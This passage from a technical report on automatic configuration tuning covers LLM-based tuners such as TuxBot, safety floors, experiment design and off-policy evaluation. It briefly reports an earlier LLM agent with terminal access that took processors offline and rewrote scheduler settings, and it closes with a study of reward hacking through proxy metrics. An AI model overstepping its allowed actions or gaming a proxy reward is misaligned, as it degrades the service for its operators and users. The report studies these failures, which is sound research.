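A floor protects only the metric it is set on. *SemaTune* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory for quick access. MLOS, a Bayesian tuner, adjusted eight Linux parameters while Memcached received 500,000 requests per second.

| Time, seconds | p99 latency, milliseconds | Requests per second | Setting |
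|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 499,995 | reasonable |
| 20 | 64.18 | 458,990 | very long busy polling, with processors kept out of deep sleep |
| 25 | 68.38 | 466,478 | long busy polling and 50-millisecond time slices |
| 150 | 1.78 | 499,390 | reasonable again |
| 225 | 15.02 | 498,136 | minimum processor speed set above the maximum |
| 250 | 54.44 | 425,471 | the same conflict, with a maximum of 3% and long busy polling |

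In busy polling, a processor keeps checking for network packets instead of waiting for a signal that one has arrived. A time slice is how long one task may run before another gets its turn.

After 25 seconds, p99 latency was almost 48 times its starting value, while throughput had fallen by only 7%. A floor at 90% of normal throughput would have caught only the last of the four bad settings. The operator of a service like this one needs a separate limit on tail latency.

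A rule that the minimum speed can't exceed the maximum would have blocked the settings tried at 225 and 250 seconds. The settings tried at 20 and 25 seconds are harder to exclude because each value is valid on its own, but the combination makes no sense for a service that must reply within a few milliseconds. Liargkovas and colleagues argue that engineers can't list all such combinations by hand because there are too many and they depend on the hardware and workload.

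Tuning fewer parameters saves time and reduces the risk to users. On PostgreSQL running TPC-C, p99 latency under MLOS rose 50% as the number of tuned parameters increased from 1 to 32. Across three workloads, including TPC-C, MLOS did best with four parameters, ending with latency about 54% below the default on average. With 41 parameters, it ended only 12% below the default, and latency during the search was about 12% above the default.

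### TuxBot's checks and two speeds

Liargkovas and colleagues built TuxBot (SemaTune in their paper's title), the language-model tuner for operating systems mentioned earlier. They built it on the idea that a model trained on documentation can identify a senseless combination of settings without trying it. TuxBot gives the model a description of each parameter, the current measurements and the results so far.

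Language models make mistakes too, so TuxBot doesn't let them run commands. In earlier experiments on TPC-C, an agent with access to a terminal took processors offline and rewrote the disk scheduler's settings. TuxBot's models can only return new values for parameters on an approved list. Ordinary code checks each value, applies it and records the model's reason. If the change fails, the previous setting stays in effect, and TuxBot restores the original settings at the end of the session.

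TuxBot uses two models because a bad setting keeps hurting users until the next decision. The fast model decides in about 1 to 2.5 seconds and makes quick corrections. The slow model takes 8 to 16 seconds, uses a longer history and revises the overall strategy. On 11 workloads, the fast model alone improved final performance by 25% on average. The slow model alone improved it by 90% and cost $0.42 per session, while using both improved it by 87% and cost $0.20.

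The main test compared TuxBot with two Bayesian tuners and two reinforcement-learning tuners on 13 workloads. Each run had 30 tuning windows of five seconds, then 20 more to measure the result. In a typical run, 16.9% of TuxBot's tuning windows were worse than the default, compared with 28.8% for MLOS. These figures exclude runs with catastrophic slowdowns, which happened with the other tuners, so they understate the difference. On Memcached, average p99 latency during tuning was 1.7 milliseconds with TuxBot, 1.5 with the default and 18.6 with MLOS.

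Still, TuxBot performed worse than doing nothing in about one window in six. It has no performance floor, so its safety depends on the value checks and on the models choosing good settings, which isn't guaranteed. It also handles only one main application per machine and suits steady traffic rather than sudden bursts. The researchers ran all the tests on one type of server.

Part of its lead over MLOS may come from a rule missing from the checking code. According to the paper, the same code checked every tuner's proposals, yet MLOS was able to set the minimum processor speed above the maximum. One extra line could have prevented that, and it would be useful to know how MLOS performs with that line added.

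### When restoring the old setting doesn't help

The worst results came from Xapian, a search engine. The table gives average p99 latency in seconds.

| Tuner | During the 30 tuning windows | In the 20 windows after that |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TuxBot | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| DQN (deep reinforcement learning) | 5.7 | 15.3 |
| MLOS | 24.8 | 80.6 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 26.0 | 70.5 |
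| Q-learning | 26.8 | 88.1 |

Liargkovas and colleagues call this a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its cause is gone. They attribute it to queues but don't trace the feedback that kept Xapian slow. MLOS and the other conventional tuners were still searching in the last 20 windows, so they may also have kept trying bad settings. The numbers alone therefore aren't enough to conclude that the default would have failed to rescue the service.

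In the queue example from the start of this section, suppose the service can handle 550 requests per second with its default setting, and customers' programs give up after ten seconds and resend the request.

1. A bad setting cuts capacity to 425 requests per second. With 500 arriving, the queue grows by 75 per second.
2. After about a minute, more than 4,250 requests are waiting, and a new one takes over ten seconds.
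3. Customers' programs give up and send their requests again. The service doesn't know that they have given up, so it processes both copies. Arrivals climb towards 1,000 per second.
4. The tuner restores the default setting, and capacity returns to 550. The queue now grows by 450 per second, six times as fast as it did under the bad setting.
5. Waiting times stay above ten seconds, so the repeated requests keep coming.

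This service can run normally at 500 requests per second or stay overloaded at 1,000 with the same setting and the same customers. Restoring the default setting helps only while the queue is short. Once the queue is long, the operator has to empty it, stop the repeated requests or turn some customers away until the service catches up.

Even if nobody repeats a request, the delay from a leftover queue makes the next setting look worse. After a full 15-minute round with the bad setting, 67,500 requests are waiting. The default can process only 50 more requests per second than arrive, so clearing the queue takes 22.5 minutes. If the tuner tries the default in the next round, it will learn that the default is bad and may move further away from it. The same could happen with OnlineTune, because the context it records describes the queries and the data, not the length of the queue.

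### Keeping dangerous trials away from users

Running fewer trials on the live system is one way to reduce the harm. The tuner in *EMIT* does most of its work on a clone of the database. To avoid copying customers' queries, it runs a mix of public benchmarks on the clone, in proportions that make the clone's internal measurements resemble those of the live database. A Bayesian optimiser then searches for good settings on the clone, and the tuner tries only a few of the best on the live database, stopping when one works well.

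This approach assumes that workloads with similar measurements respond similarly to settings. *EMIT* acknowledges that public benchmarks may not be able to imitate every workload. The clone also costs money, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues designed OnlineTune to work without one. They still suggest combining the two approaches in future, using trials on copies to guide the live tuner's search.

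A test machine can also collect information about crashes. Lysenstøen (2026), in *SLO-Guard*, describes a tuner for vLLM, the language-model engine mentioned earlier, in which many plausible settings either crash or miss their latency targets. The tuner uses random local search followed by a form of Bayesian optimisation. It starts a new engine for every trial and sorts crashes by when they happen:

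- In a start-up failure, the engine never becomes ready, usually because it runs out of graphics memory.
- In a preflight failure, the engine starts but can't answer a single short request, usually because two options conflict.
- In a runtime failure, the engine passes that check but returns errors under load.

SLO-Guard records bad settings by type of failure and tries similar settings less often. Sorting by type helps because each type has a different cause. A memory failure, for instance, is a reason to avoid other settings that need a lot of memory, but not every setting that shares an option with the one that failed.

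After the first six of 15 trials, SLO-Guard gives the whole history to the Bayesian optimiser, with each crash entered as an extreme violation of the limits. The optimiser estimates where good and bad settings are concentrated, then picks settings that are much more typical of the good group. If it discarded the crashes, it could easily try settings almost identical to those that caused them. CDBTune's penalty of −100 for a crash serves a similar purpose, but it doesn't distinguish between causes.

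SLO-Guard also corrects settings before running them. Suppose a graphics card has room for 960,000 tokens (pieces of text) after loading the model. A setting that allows 256 simultaneous requests of up to 4,096 tokens each could need room for 1,048,576. SLO-Guard would reduce the maximum length of each request to 3,750 tokens, and would lower the number of requests only if that weren't enough.

None of the 150 trials in the main comparison crashed, with either SLO-Guard or random search, so the experiments don't show whether learning from crashes works. Lysenstøen thinks the corrections may have prevented crashes, but hasn't tested the tuner without them. SLO-Guard's best latency was no better than random search's, but it spent more trials on fast settings, an average of 10.2 out of 15 compared with 7.4. A single on/off option explained over 95% of the differences in latency, so this advantage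 mostly came from finding that option and keeping it. The experiments covered only one small model on one type of graphics card.

For a live service, the preflight check is probably the most useful part. An operator can apply a new setting to a machine that isn't receiving traffic, send that machine one test request, and let users reach it only if it responds.

### Setting up the safeguards

An operator can add these safeguards in the following order. The numbers come from the queue example and would differ for other services.

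1. **Start from the default.** Run it for several rounds at busy and quiet times before tuning anything. This shows how much performance varies when the setting doesn't change.
2. **Bound the step.** Let the tuner move each parameter by at most about 5% of its range at first, and allow longer steps only after good results. Handle special values such as 0 separately.
3. **Set a floor.** Include tail latency as well as throughput. Allow for normal variation, since the default itself will fall below its own average in about half of all rounds. If throughput usually varies by 5%, a floor 10% below the average would avoid most false alarms.
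4. **Abort early.** Check the floor every few seconds with code that runs separately from the tuner, and restore the default as soon as performance stays below it. If this happens after 30 seconds, only 2,250 requests are waiting, and customers haven't yet started to repeat them. Give the tuner a low reward for the aborted trial, or it may try the same setting again.
5. **Drain the queue before the next trial.** Keep the default in place until queue length and latency are back to normal, and leave this period out of the reward. Clearing 2,250 requests takes about 45 seconds. If the queue is still growing after a few minutes, stop tuning and reduce the incoming traffic, because the default setting can no longer fix the overload by itself.

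## Measuring whether the agent's changes helped

To find out whether an agent helped, engineers have to estimate what would have happened without it. The agent's log contains results only for the settings that ran, not for the alternatives over the same period. Traffic, data and hardware also change during tuning, so performance can improve for reasons unrelated to the agent. The agent's earlier choices also affect the conditions for its later ones, for instance by leaving a queue or a full cache.

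### Why before and after isn't enough

Comparing tuned machines with a control group in the same week is probably more reliable than comparing the week before tuning with the week after. Karthikeyan and colleagues tested this on Workload Manager (WLM), the background-task scheduler from their main deployment. They randomly divided a cluster of 450 machines in South America into two groups of 225. For six weeks they recorded healthy utilisation, the share of time a machine's disk was neither over-used nor under-used. Healthy utilisation within the same group changed by 1% to 32% from week to week, while the two groups differed by only 1–2% in any one week.

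A tuner that did nothing could therefore have appeared to change healthy utilisation by almost a third. This change over time, called drift, is larger than most of the gains tuners achieve.

Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, had the same problem with video traffic at Netflix. They took a week when they had changed nothing, split the days into "before" and "after", and compared 24 measures of network and video quality. Wherever they put the split, most of the measures showed a false difference. Weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic, and a single split can't divide both evenly between the two periods.

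The usual remedy is a controlled experiment. Engineers randomly choose some machines to run the agent (the treatment group), leave the rest on their old values (the control group), and compare the groups over the same days. Drift then affects both groups about equally.

### The experiments on Workload Manager

Karthikeyan and colleagues ran three such experiments, each with equal numbers of machines in the two groups. In each, SelfTune tuned how often WLM checks a machine's load. The reward was either healthy utilisation or the grant ratio, the share of submitted tasks that WLM runs. The gains in the table come from comparing the 25th-percentile, median and 75th-percentile machines of the two groups.

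| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in each group | 144 | 1,000 | 1,950 |
| Length, days | 30 | 49 | 38 |
| Reward | grant ratio | grant ratio | healthy processor utilisation |
| Gain in grant ratio | 214% / 178% / 169% | 34% / 37% / 25% | 18% / 18% / 20% |
| Gain in healthy utilisation | not significant | not significant | 2% / 1% / 3% |

(For the median gain in healthy utilisation in cluster 3, the paper's text gives about 2%, while its table gives 1%.)

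The gain in cluster 1 is so large because the control group was doing badly. A grant ratio can't exceed 1, so if the median rose to 2.78 times the control group's, the control median was at most 0.36. WLM was therefore rejecting at least 64% of tasks on a typical control machine, where it still checked the load every 20 minutes, an interval that Karthikeyan and colleagues call obsolete.

Half of the treated machines in that cluster settled between 5.05 and 6.08 minutes. Setting every machine to six minutes by hand might have captured most of the gain. The experiments didn't include a third group with a good fixed value, which would have separated the benefit of continuous tuning from the benefit of replacing a bad default. The researchers also chose clusters that were performing poorly, so the gains are probably larger than they would be in an average cluster.

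A fourth test, on 750 machines in the Asia-Pacific region, measured throughput, which was not part of the reward. Karthikeyan and colleagues switched SelfTune on in a random half of the cluster in the first week of January 2022. The two halves had completed similar numbers of background tasks before the test, but throughput in the half with SelfTune rose by up to 17% over the other half. The difference disappeared when they switched SelfTune off on 21 January.

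Switching the agent off again makes the result more convincing, because if the treated half had received easier work by chance in January, its advantage would probably have continued after the tuning stopped. The 17% is the largest difference during the test, though, so it's an upper estimate of the benefit.

### When the two groups affect each other

A controlled experiment relies on the assumption that the control machines behave as they would if the agent weren't running anywhere. This assumption fails if the treated machines affect the control machines, which statisticians call interference.

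Suppose a load balancer distributes requests among machines that can each process 100 requests per second and each receive 80. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals, the average response time in seconds is 1 / (capacity − arrivals), which here is 1/20, or 50 milliseconds. The agent finds a setting that raises capacity to 105. The setting also makes a machine report sooner that it's busy, so the load balancer moves five requests per second from each treated machine to a control machine.

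| Situation | Capacity | Requests received per second | Average response, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine has the setting | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Half have it: treated machines | 105 | 75 | 33 |
| Half have it: control machines | 100 | 85 | 67 |
| Every machine has the setting | 105 | 80 | 40 |

In the experiment, the response time is 33 milliseconds on machines with the setting and 67 in the control group, a 50% reduction. Once every machine has the setting, they all report being busy equally early and none can pass its work to another. The response time is then 40 milliseconds, only 20% below the original 50, because much of the apparent gain came from slowing down the control group.

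Interference can also hide a gain. Suppose the setting only raises capacity, and the load balancer sends more work to faster machines until all response times are equal. The treated machines then receive 82.5 requests per second and the control machines 77.5, and both groups respond in 44 milliseconds. The experiment shows no difference in response time, although the setting would cut response times by 20% if every machine had it.

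Spang and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of error in a laboratory test where ten applications shared one network link, each using either one or two connections. The link divides its capacity equally among connections, so applications with two always got twice as much throughput as those with one. An experiment that gave a second connection to any fraction of the applications would therefore have shown a 100% gain. But when all ten used two, each got the same throughput as when all ten used one, and the share of data that had to be sent again tripled.

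An agent might tune the number of connections an application opens. If each application had its own agent, rewarded for that application's throughput, each agent would learn to open more connections, because doing so raises its application's throughput whatever the others do. Interference can therefore mislead the agent during learning as well as the engineers who evaluate it.

Spang and colleagues found the opposite error in a test with Netflix, which had lowered the maximum data rate of its videos in 2020 to relieve networks during the pandemic. They used two similar links that were congested every evening and applied the cap to 95% of the traffic on one and 5% on the other. The test ran for five days and covered about 14 million viewing sessions.

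| Comparison | Difference in average throughput |
|---|---|
| Capped and uncapped traffic on the same link | −5% |
| Capped traffic on the mostly capped link and uncapped traffic on the other | +12% |
| Uncapped traffic on the mostly capped link and uncapped traffic on the other | +16% |

The cap made the network faster for everyone, including viewers whose videos weren't capped, so there was almost no difference between capped and uncapped viewers on the same link. An ordinary experiment on either link would have suggested that the cap made the network slightly slower. Spang and colleagues found only two of Netflix's thousands of links that were similar and congested enough for this test, so few operators could copy the design.

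WLM's design makes interference unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Each machine stores its own data, runs its own scheduler and has its own agent. A task that needs the data on one machine can't easily move to another, so a treated machine can rarely take work from a control machine or push work onto it. But the machines may share network capacity, and the results of one task may create work elsewhere. If the same data exists on several machines, rejected tasks might also run on another copy. Karthikeyan and colleagues don't discuss these possibilities. Switching the agent on and off doesn't rule out interference either, because a gain caused by interference would also vanish when tuning stopped. It would help to compare the control group's throughput during the test with that of a similar cluster where no machine ran the agent.

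### Alternating the treatment over time

If machines in a cluster affect one another, engineers can run a switchback experiment, in which they switch the whole cluster between the agent and the old values and compare the periods. It is important to choose at random which periods get the agent, so that holidays, weekends and other software updates are unlikely to coincide with its use.

Spang and colleagues simulated such an experiment with the Netflix data by taking data from the mostly capped link on some days and the mostly uncapped link on others. The estimates were close to those from comparing the two links directly, though less precise because they used half the data. Simulating a single switch from one link to the other gave reasonable estimates for most measures but biased estimates for three, including throughput.

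The weakness of switching is that one period can affect the next, which is called carry-over. In the queue example from the previous section, a bad setting left 67,500 requests waiting after 15 minutes, and the default needed 22.5 minutes to clear them. With hourly switching, the default could spend more than a third of its hour clearing the agent's leftover queue, which would make the agent look better than it was. A restart that empties the cache causes the same problem, because the next setting starts with a slow cache.

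Engineers can reduce carry-over by discarding the beginning of each period or making the periods longer, but both leave less data. Results within a period tend to rise and fall together, so it's safest to count each period as one observation, however many requests it contains. Spang and colleagues suggest starting with periods of one day for network software.

With daily switching, small gains take months to detect. Suppose throughput varies by 5% from day to day (one standard deviation) after allowing for weekdays and weekends. With n days for each option, the standard error of the difference is

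$$5\% \times \sqrt{2/n}$$

Two weeks give seven days for each option and a standard error of 2.7%, so a 17% gain would be obvious, but a 2% gain would be indistinguishable from noise. Each option would need 50 days for a 2% gain to equal two standard errors. The improvement in healthy utilisation in WLM's cluster 3 would have been very hard to detect this way. Parallel groups are better for detecting small gains when interference is unlikely.

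When a learning agent is off during a switchback test, it should keep what it has learned, and it shouldn't receive the old setting's rewards as if it had chosen that setting. It still gets only half as many rewards as it would in continuous use, so a short test may understate what it can eventually achieve.

### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Live experiments expose users to every policy under test. Off-policy evaluation avoids this by using the log of an old policy to estimate how well a new one would have done. The old policy must have made some of its choices at random, and the log must include the probability of each choice. *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems* points out that many systems already make random choices, for instance when a load balancer picks a server, and that the information these choices leave in the logs usually goes unused.

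The basic method is inverse propensity scoring. It keeps the rounds in which the new policy would have made the same choice as the old one, and gives more weight to choices the old policy rarely made. For a log of n rounds,

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r_i}{p_i}\,\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_i) = a_i]$$

where π is the new policy, x is what it knows at the start of a round, a is the setting that ran, p is the probability with which the old policy chose it, and r is the reward. The last factor is 1 if the new policy agrees with the logged choice and 0 if it doesn't.

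In the invented log below, the old policy used a small buffer with probability 0.75 and a large one with probability 0.25. The new policy would use the large buffer in busy hours and the small one in quiet hours.

| Round | Traffic | Buffer that ran | Probability | Reward | New policy's choice | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | busy | small | 0.75 | 4 | large | 0 |
| 2 | busy | small | 0.75 | 5 | large | 0 |
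| 3 | busy | large | 0.25 | 9 | large | 36 |
| 4 | busy | small | 0.75 | 6 | large | 0 |
| 5 | quiet | small | 0.75 | 8 | small | 10.7 |
| 6 | quiet | small | 0.75 | 7 | small | 9.3 |
| 7 | quiet | large | 0.25 | 6 | small | 0 |
| 8 | quiet | small | 0.75 | 9 | small | 12 |

The contributions add up to 68, so the estimate is 68 / 8 = 8.5, compared with the old policy's average of 6.75. More than half of the total comes from round 3. If that round's reward had been 4 instead of 9, the estimate would have been 6.0 and the old policy's average about 6.1, so the new policy would have looked slightly worse.

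The estimate is noisy for choices the agent rarely makes. According to *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014), the variance grows with 1/p − 1, where p is the probability of making the choice. This term is 3 when p is 0.25 and 99 when p is 0.01, so an engineer would need about 33 times as many rounds to evaluate the rarer choice equally well. The paper recommends keeping every probability above a fixed minimum.

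A setting that the old policy never chose has a probability of zero, so the log contains no results for it. The formula still produces an estimate, with nothing to show that those results are missing. If the old policy had always used the small buffer in busy hours, the four busy rounds would contribute nothing, and the estimate would be about 4 even if the large buffer worked perfectly. If the log recorded minutes of downtime instead, the same gap would make the untested setting appear to cause none.

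Many of the tuners in this report leave logs that are nearly useless for this purpose. OnlineTune normally runs the safe candidate with the highest upper bound, so other settings have no chance of being chosen. Bluefin chooses at random, but only among settings close to its current one. HybridBandits is more suitable, at least for its named options, because it sometimes picks a combination completely at random and already calculates the probabilities.

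For some parameters, testing one value also shows what other values would have done. Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *SAYER*, studied how long Microsoft's Azure cloud should wait for an unresponsive machine before restarting it, from 1 to 10 minutes. Waiting seven minutes also shows what would have happened after any shorter wait. If the machine recovers after two minutes, the outcome of every possible wait is known. SAYER uses these extra results and adjusts their weights to account for how likely each one was to appear in the log. The same approach should suit other time limits, such as how long Azure Functions keeps a customer's code in memory.

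Without this adjustment, the extra results can be misleading, because they add much more evidence about short waits than long ones. Lécuyer and colleagues had two months of records from a period when Azure always waited the full ten minutes, so they knew how well any policy would have performed. They then removed the results that a later, more selective policy wouldn't have produced. A simple estimate from the remaining data was off by 9%, and adding more data made the estimate more precise without reducing this error.

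Inverse propensity scoring also assumes that a choice doesn't affect later rounds. Lécuyer and colleagues consider this reasonable for restarting machines, but note that it fails when a choice changes the system's load or the contents of a cache. The resulting error can be large, as in the queue example. Suppose the old policy used the bad setting in only one round out of ten, so the queue was usually empty when that round began. Over 15 minutes the wait grew from nothing to 159 seconds, averaging about 80 seconds, and an estimate from the log would give the same average for a policy that always used the setting. Under that policy, however, the second round would start with 67,500 requests already waiting and average about 240 seconds, and each later round would be worse.

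### Replays of traffic that would have been different

A simulator can test settings that were never used on the real system. Many simulators do this by replaying a trace, which is a recording of the conditions on a real system. The result is reliable only if the new setting would not have changed those conditions.

Azure Functions comes close to meeting this requirement. Customers' requests arrive at about the same times regardless of how long the service keeps their code in memory, so Karthikeyan and colleagues could replay the requests with different time limits. Databases often don't meet it. If users wait for one query to finish before sending the next, a faster database receives more queries per minute, and a replay that keeps the original timing misses that extra load.

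In *CausalSim*, Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) measured this error for video streaming. A streaming program downloads video in short pieces and picks a quality for each, trying to avoid stalls, in which playback stops because the next piece hasn't arrived. Simulators usually replay recorded download speeds, but the speed depends partly on the quality the program chose. A connection takes time to reach full speed, and a small, low-quality piece may finish downloading before then.

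Suppose a program downloaded a 4-megabyte piece of a film in two seconds, an average of 2 megabytes per second. A simulator that reuses this speed predicts that a 1-megabyte piece would take half a second. If the smaller download would have averaged 1 megabyte per second, it would have taken one second. Errors like this add up over thousands of pieces.

Alomar and colleagues used more than ten months of data from Puffer, a public streaming service that randomly assigns viewers to different programs for choosing video quality. CausalSim attributes each recorded speed to the program's choice and a hidden network condition that the choice couldn't affect. It can separate the two because random assignment means that, on average, every program must have run under the same mix of network conditions. CausalSim therefore trains a neural network to find hidden conditions with the same distribution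 for every program. To simulate a new program, it keeps the hidden conditions and recalculates the speeds.

The researchers then used Bayesian optimisation in the simulator to tune one program's parameters, and deployed the tuned program on Puffer. They compared its stall rate with that of BBA, another program running on the service.

| Source of the figure | Tuned program's stall rate, relative to BBA |
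|---|---|
| Standard replay simulator | 1.34 times |
| Live deployment | 0.7 times |

An engineer with only the standard simulator would have rejected a setting that reduced stalls by 30%. CausalSim's predicted stall rates were off by as much as 28%, while the standard simulator's errors ranged from 49% to 68%. CausalSim needs data from a randomised trial of several programs, so it reduces the number of live experiments but doesn't eliminate them.

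### Settings that work on one machine and fail on another

Even a test on the real software can mislead if it runs on only one machine. Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis (2025), in *TUNA*, measured more than 43,000 virtual machines on Azure over 68 weeks. The standard deviation between machines was below 0.4% of the mean for processor and disk speeds, about 5% for memory, and roughly 9–14% for processor caches and operating-system calls. A single machine watched for the whole period varied much less than the group, so repeating a test on the same machine doesn't reveal these differences.

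Noise slows down the search for good settings. In one experiment, adding 5% random noise to the results a Bayesian tuner received raised the number of trials it needed to reach the same performance from 40 to 100. With 10% noise, the slowdown was more than fourfold.

A more serious problem appeared when they moved the winning settings to new machines. They tuned PostgreSQL 30 times, each time on a different machine, and tried each winner on ten others. By their count, 13 of the 30 winners were unstable, and some lost over 70% of their performance on certain machines. (The paper's abstract mentions a proportion as high as 63.3%, which would be 19 of 30.)

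Ordinary noise couldn't explain losses of that size. The cause was PostgreSQL's query planner, which estimates how much work each way of running a query would take and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. For one query, two plans had almost equal estimates, but one took about a hundred times as long. With some settings, tiny differences between machines were enough to make the planner pick the slow plan.

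TUNA looks for such settings by testing promising ones on more machines:

1. It runs each new setting on one machine and drops the poor ones.
2. It runs the better ones on a few more machines, and the best on all ten.
3. It compares the highest and lowest results. If they differ by more than 30% of the mean, it treats the setting as unstable and halves its score.
4. For stable settings, it uses measurements such as processor and memory use to correct for differences between machines, and then reports the lowest result to the tuner.

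For example, results of 500, 450 and 530 transactions per second differ by up to 80, or 16% of the mean, so the setting is stable. The corrected results are 500, 460 and 520, and the tuner receives the lowest, 460.

PostgreSQL databases tuned with TUNA averaged 1,925 transactions per second on the TPC-C benchmark, slightly below the 1,989 from tuning on a single machine, but results for the same setting varied only a third as much between machines. On a reporting workload from Microsoft, databases with TUNA's settings took 33 seconds, compared with 63 for single-machine tuning. Both methods had eight hours in these comparisons, but TUNA used ten machines instead of one. In a TPC-C test with equal numbers of runs, TUNA's average was 9% higher.

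Using the lowest result makes sense for a setting that will go to thousands of machines. It matters less for an agent like WLM's, which learns separately on each machine and doesn't have to transfer its settings to others.

### Why the best of many trials looks too good

After a series of trials, a tuner usually recommends the setting with the highest score. That setting is likely to be good, but it's also likely to have been lucky, so its score overstates its performance.

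If every setting gives exactly 1,000 transactions per second, tuning can't help. But if the measurements have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5%, the highest of 50 results will be about 2.25 standard deviations above the true value. The tuner will report about 1,112 transactions per second, an 11% improvement that doesn't exist. The false gain grows with the number of trials.

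| Settings tried once each | Expected false gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% |
| 50 | 11.2% |
| 100 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.2% |

Real differences between settings make the search worthwhile but don't remove the bias. Suppose the true performance of the 50 settings has a standard deviation of 3%, and the noise is still 5%. The measured results then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 5²), or 5.8%, so the best one should appear about 13% above average. Only 3² / (3² + 5²), or 26%, of that lead is real, so its true advantage is about 3.5%.

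Engineers can find the true figure only by measuring the winner again and ignoring the score that got it selected. Ten new runs each of the winner and the default, in alternating order, would give a standard error of 2.2%, which is still too large to confirm a 3.5% gain. Forty runs each would reduce it to 1.1%. If engineers retest several finalists and pick the best, they need fresh runs of that one too, because they have made another selection.

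In the TUNA experiments, two of the settings chosen by single-machine tuning scored 1,744 and 2,040 transactions per second during the search. On new machines, both averaged less than the default's score of about 850.

A tuner can also keep the default value until it has strong evidence that another is better. *DynaJET* (Taht, Mitic and colleagues, 2020) uses a statistical method to do this for the Java software that runs Spark jobs. Each job consists of hundreds of short-lived worker processes, so the tuner can try different values within the same job. For one query, about 45 results for each of seven values still left the uncertainty ranges too wide to identify the best value. The ranges were much narrower for a query with 20 times as much data.

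Taht and colleagues also calculated average speed by dividing the total data read by the workers' combined time, so that a few fast workers that read very little data couldn't make a setting look good. Suppose one worker reads 1,000 megabytes in ten seconds and another reads 10 megabytes in 0.05 seconds. The mean of their two speeds is 150 megabytes per second, but together they read 1,010 megabytes in a combined 10.05 seconds, or about 100 megabytes per second.

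The same selection effect appears when a tuner saves time with a simplified test. *WATER* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tunes databases by running only some of the workload's queries in most trials. A setting that performs best on those queries may be worse than average on the rest, so WATER reruns the most promising settings on the full workload and judges them by that result.

### How long a measured gain lasts

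A carefully measured gain can still disappear when the workload changes. In the MySQL test by Zhang and colleagues described in the previous section, settings tuned offline beat the default at first but performed worse than it after 75 minutes of changing traffic. They would have passed a test in the first half hour. Zhang and colleagues also found that the database almost tripled in size during 33 hours of the TPC-C benchmark, so settings can go out of date even when the types of query stay the same.

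The 75 minutes depend on how quickly the researchers changed the workload, and a real service might take weeks to move as far. An operator can watch for the change by permanently leaving a small random group of machines on the default. If the standard deviation between machines is 20%, the average of 50 such machines has a standard error of 2.8%. In a cluster of 1,000 machines, those 50 make up 5% of the capacity and would be enough to reveal that the tuned machines had fallen 10% behind the default.

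## How optimising a measured proxy goes wrong

An agent can raise its reward while making the service worse, because the reward is only a proxy for the goal people care about. Researchers call this reward hacking, though most of the ways it can happen in configuration tuning involve no trickery.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. If the agent can choose any policy, including partly random ones, a proxy is unhackable only in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant.

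Since almost every useful proxy fails that test, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for a definition with a threshold. The proxy must correlate with the goal under some reference policy, and hacking occurs if maximising the proxy gives a worse result than that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the condition as

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

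where J is the expected true reward, the policy on the left is the one that maximises the proxy, and the policy on the right is the reference. In configuration tuning, the natural reference is leaving the current values alone. The test is then whether the service is doing worse than if nobody had switched the agent on.

### Why a strong correlation can break

Suppose a server executes useful instructions, U, and wasted ones, W, such as checking over and over whether a lock is free. The proxy is the total, U + W. The goal is U − W, because wasted instructions delay useful ones. In ordinary operation U rises and falls with traffic and has a standard deviation of 10, while W hardly changes and has a standard deviation of 1. If the two vary independently, the correlation between proxy and goal is

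$$\frac{10^2 - 1^2}{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.98$$

An engineer who saw this figure would probably accept the proxy. The agent then finds two settings.

| Setting | Change in U | Change in W | Change in proxy | Change in goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| B | 0 | +50 | +50 | −50 |

The agent picks B. The correlation of 0.98 came from changes in traffic, but the agent's settings change W, which had hardly varied before. The agent also searches for the settings that raise the proxy most, so it tends to find ones where the proxy is a poor measure of the goal.

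Engineers need measurements from rounds in which the agent's own parameters changed. They could get these by trying a few dozen random settings on a test copy and measuring both the proxy and the goal for each. They would learn much more from this than from a year of logs from ordinary operation, which would only show the same 0.98.

### A signal that doesn't follow performance

Some operators have to choose a proxy because they can't see the application's response times, which a proprietary or very old program may not expose. Hardware counters are always available, so they look like a reasonable substitute.

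*TuxBot* tested two of these counters on PostgreSQL with a benchmark that imitates Wikipedia. MLOS, the Bayesian tuner from the Memcached example, adjusted Linux parameters in separate runs to optimise p99 latency, instructions per cycle or cache misses. Instructions per cycle is the number of instructions the processor completes per clock tick, and a cache miss occurs when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. MLOS improved on the default when it optimised p99 latency directly, but when it optimised either counter, p99 latency ended up about twice as high as in the direct run.

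Both counters can improve even when performance does not. A processor that spins in a tight loop while it waits can complete many instructions per cycle, and a database that handles fewer queries may cause fewer cache misses. More generally, very different combinations of scheduling, memory pressure and disk activity can produce the same counter value.

The table shows average improvement over the default on 11 workloads. It leaves out Xapian and Memcached, where the conventional tuners caused extreme slowdowns.

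| Information used for tuning | MLOS | TuxBot |
|---|---|---|
| The application's own metric | +50.5% | +87.2% |
| Instructions per cycle | −24.1% | +47.2% |
| Cache misses | −22.8% | not given |
| All system measurements together | not possible | +64.0% |

MLOS did worse than the default with either counter, so these runs meet the stricter definition of reward hacking. TuxBot still made gains when instructions per cycle was its only signal, possibly because its language models also use information about what each parameter does instead of only raising that number. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

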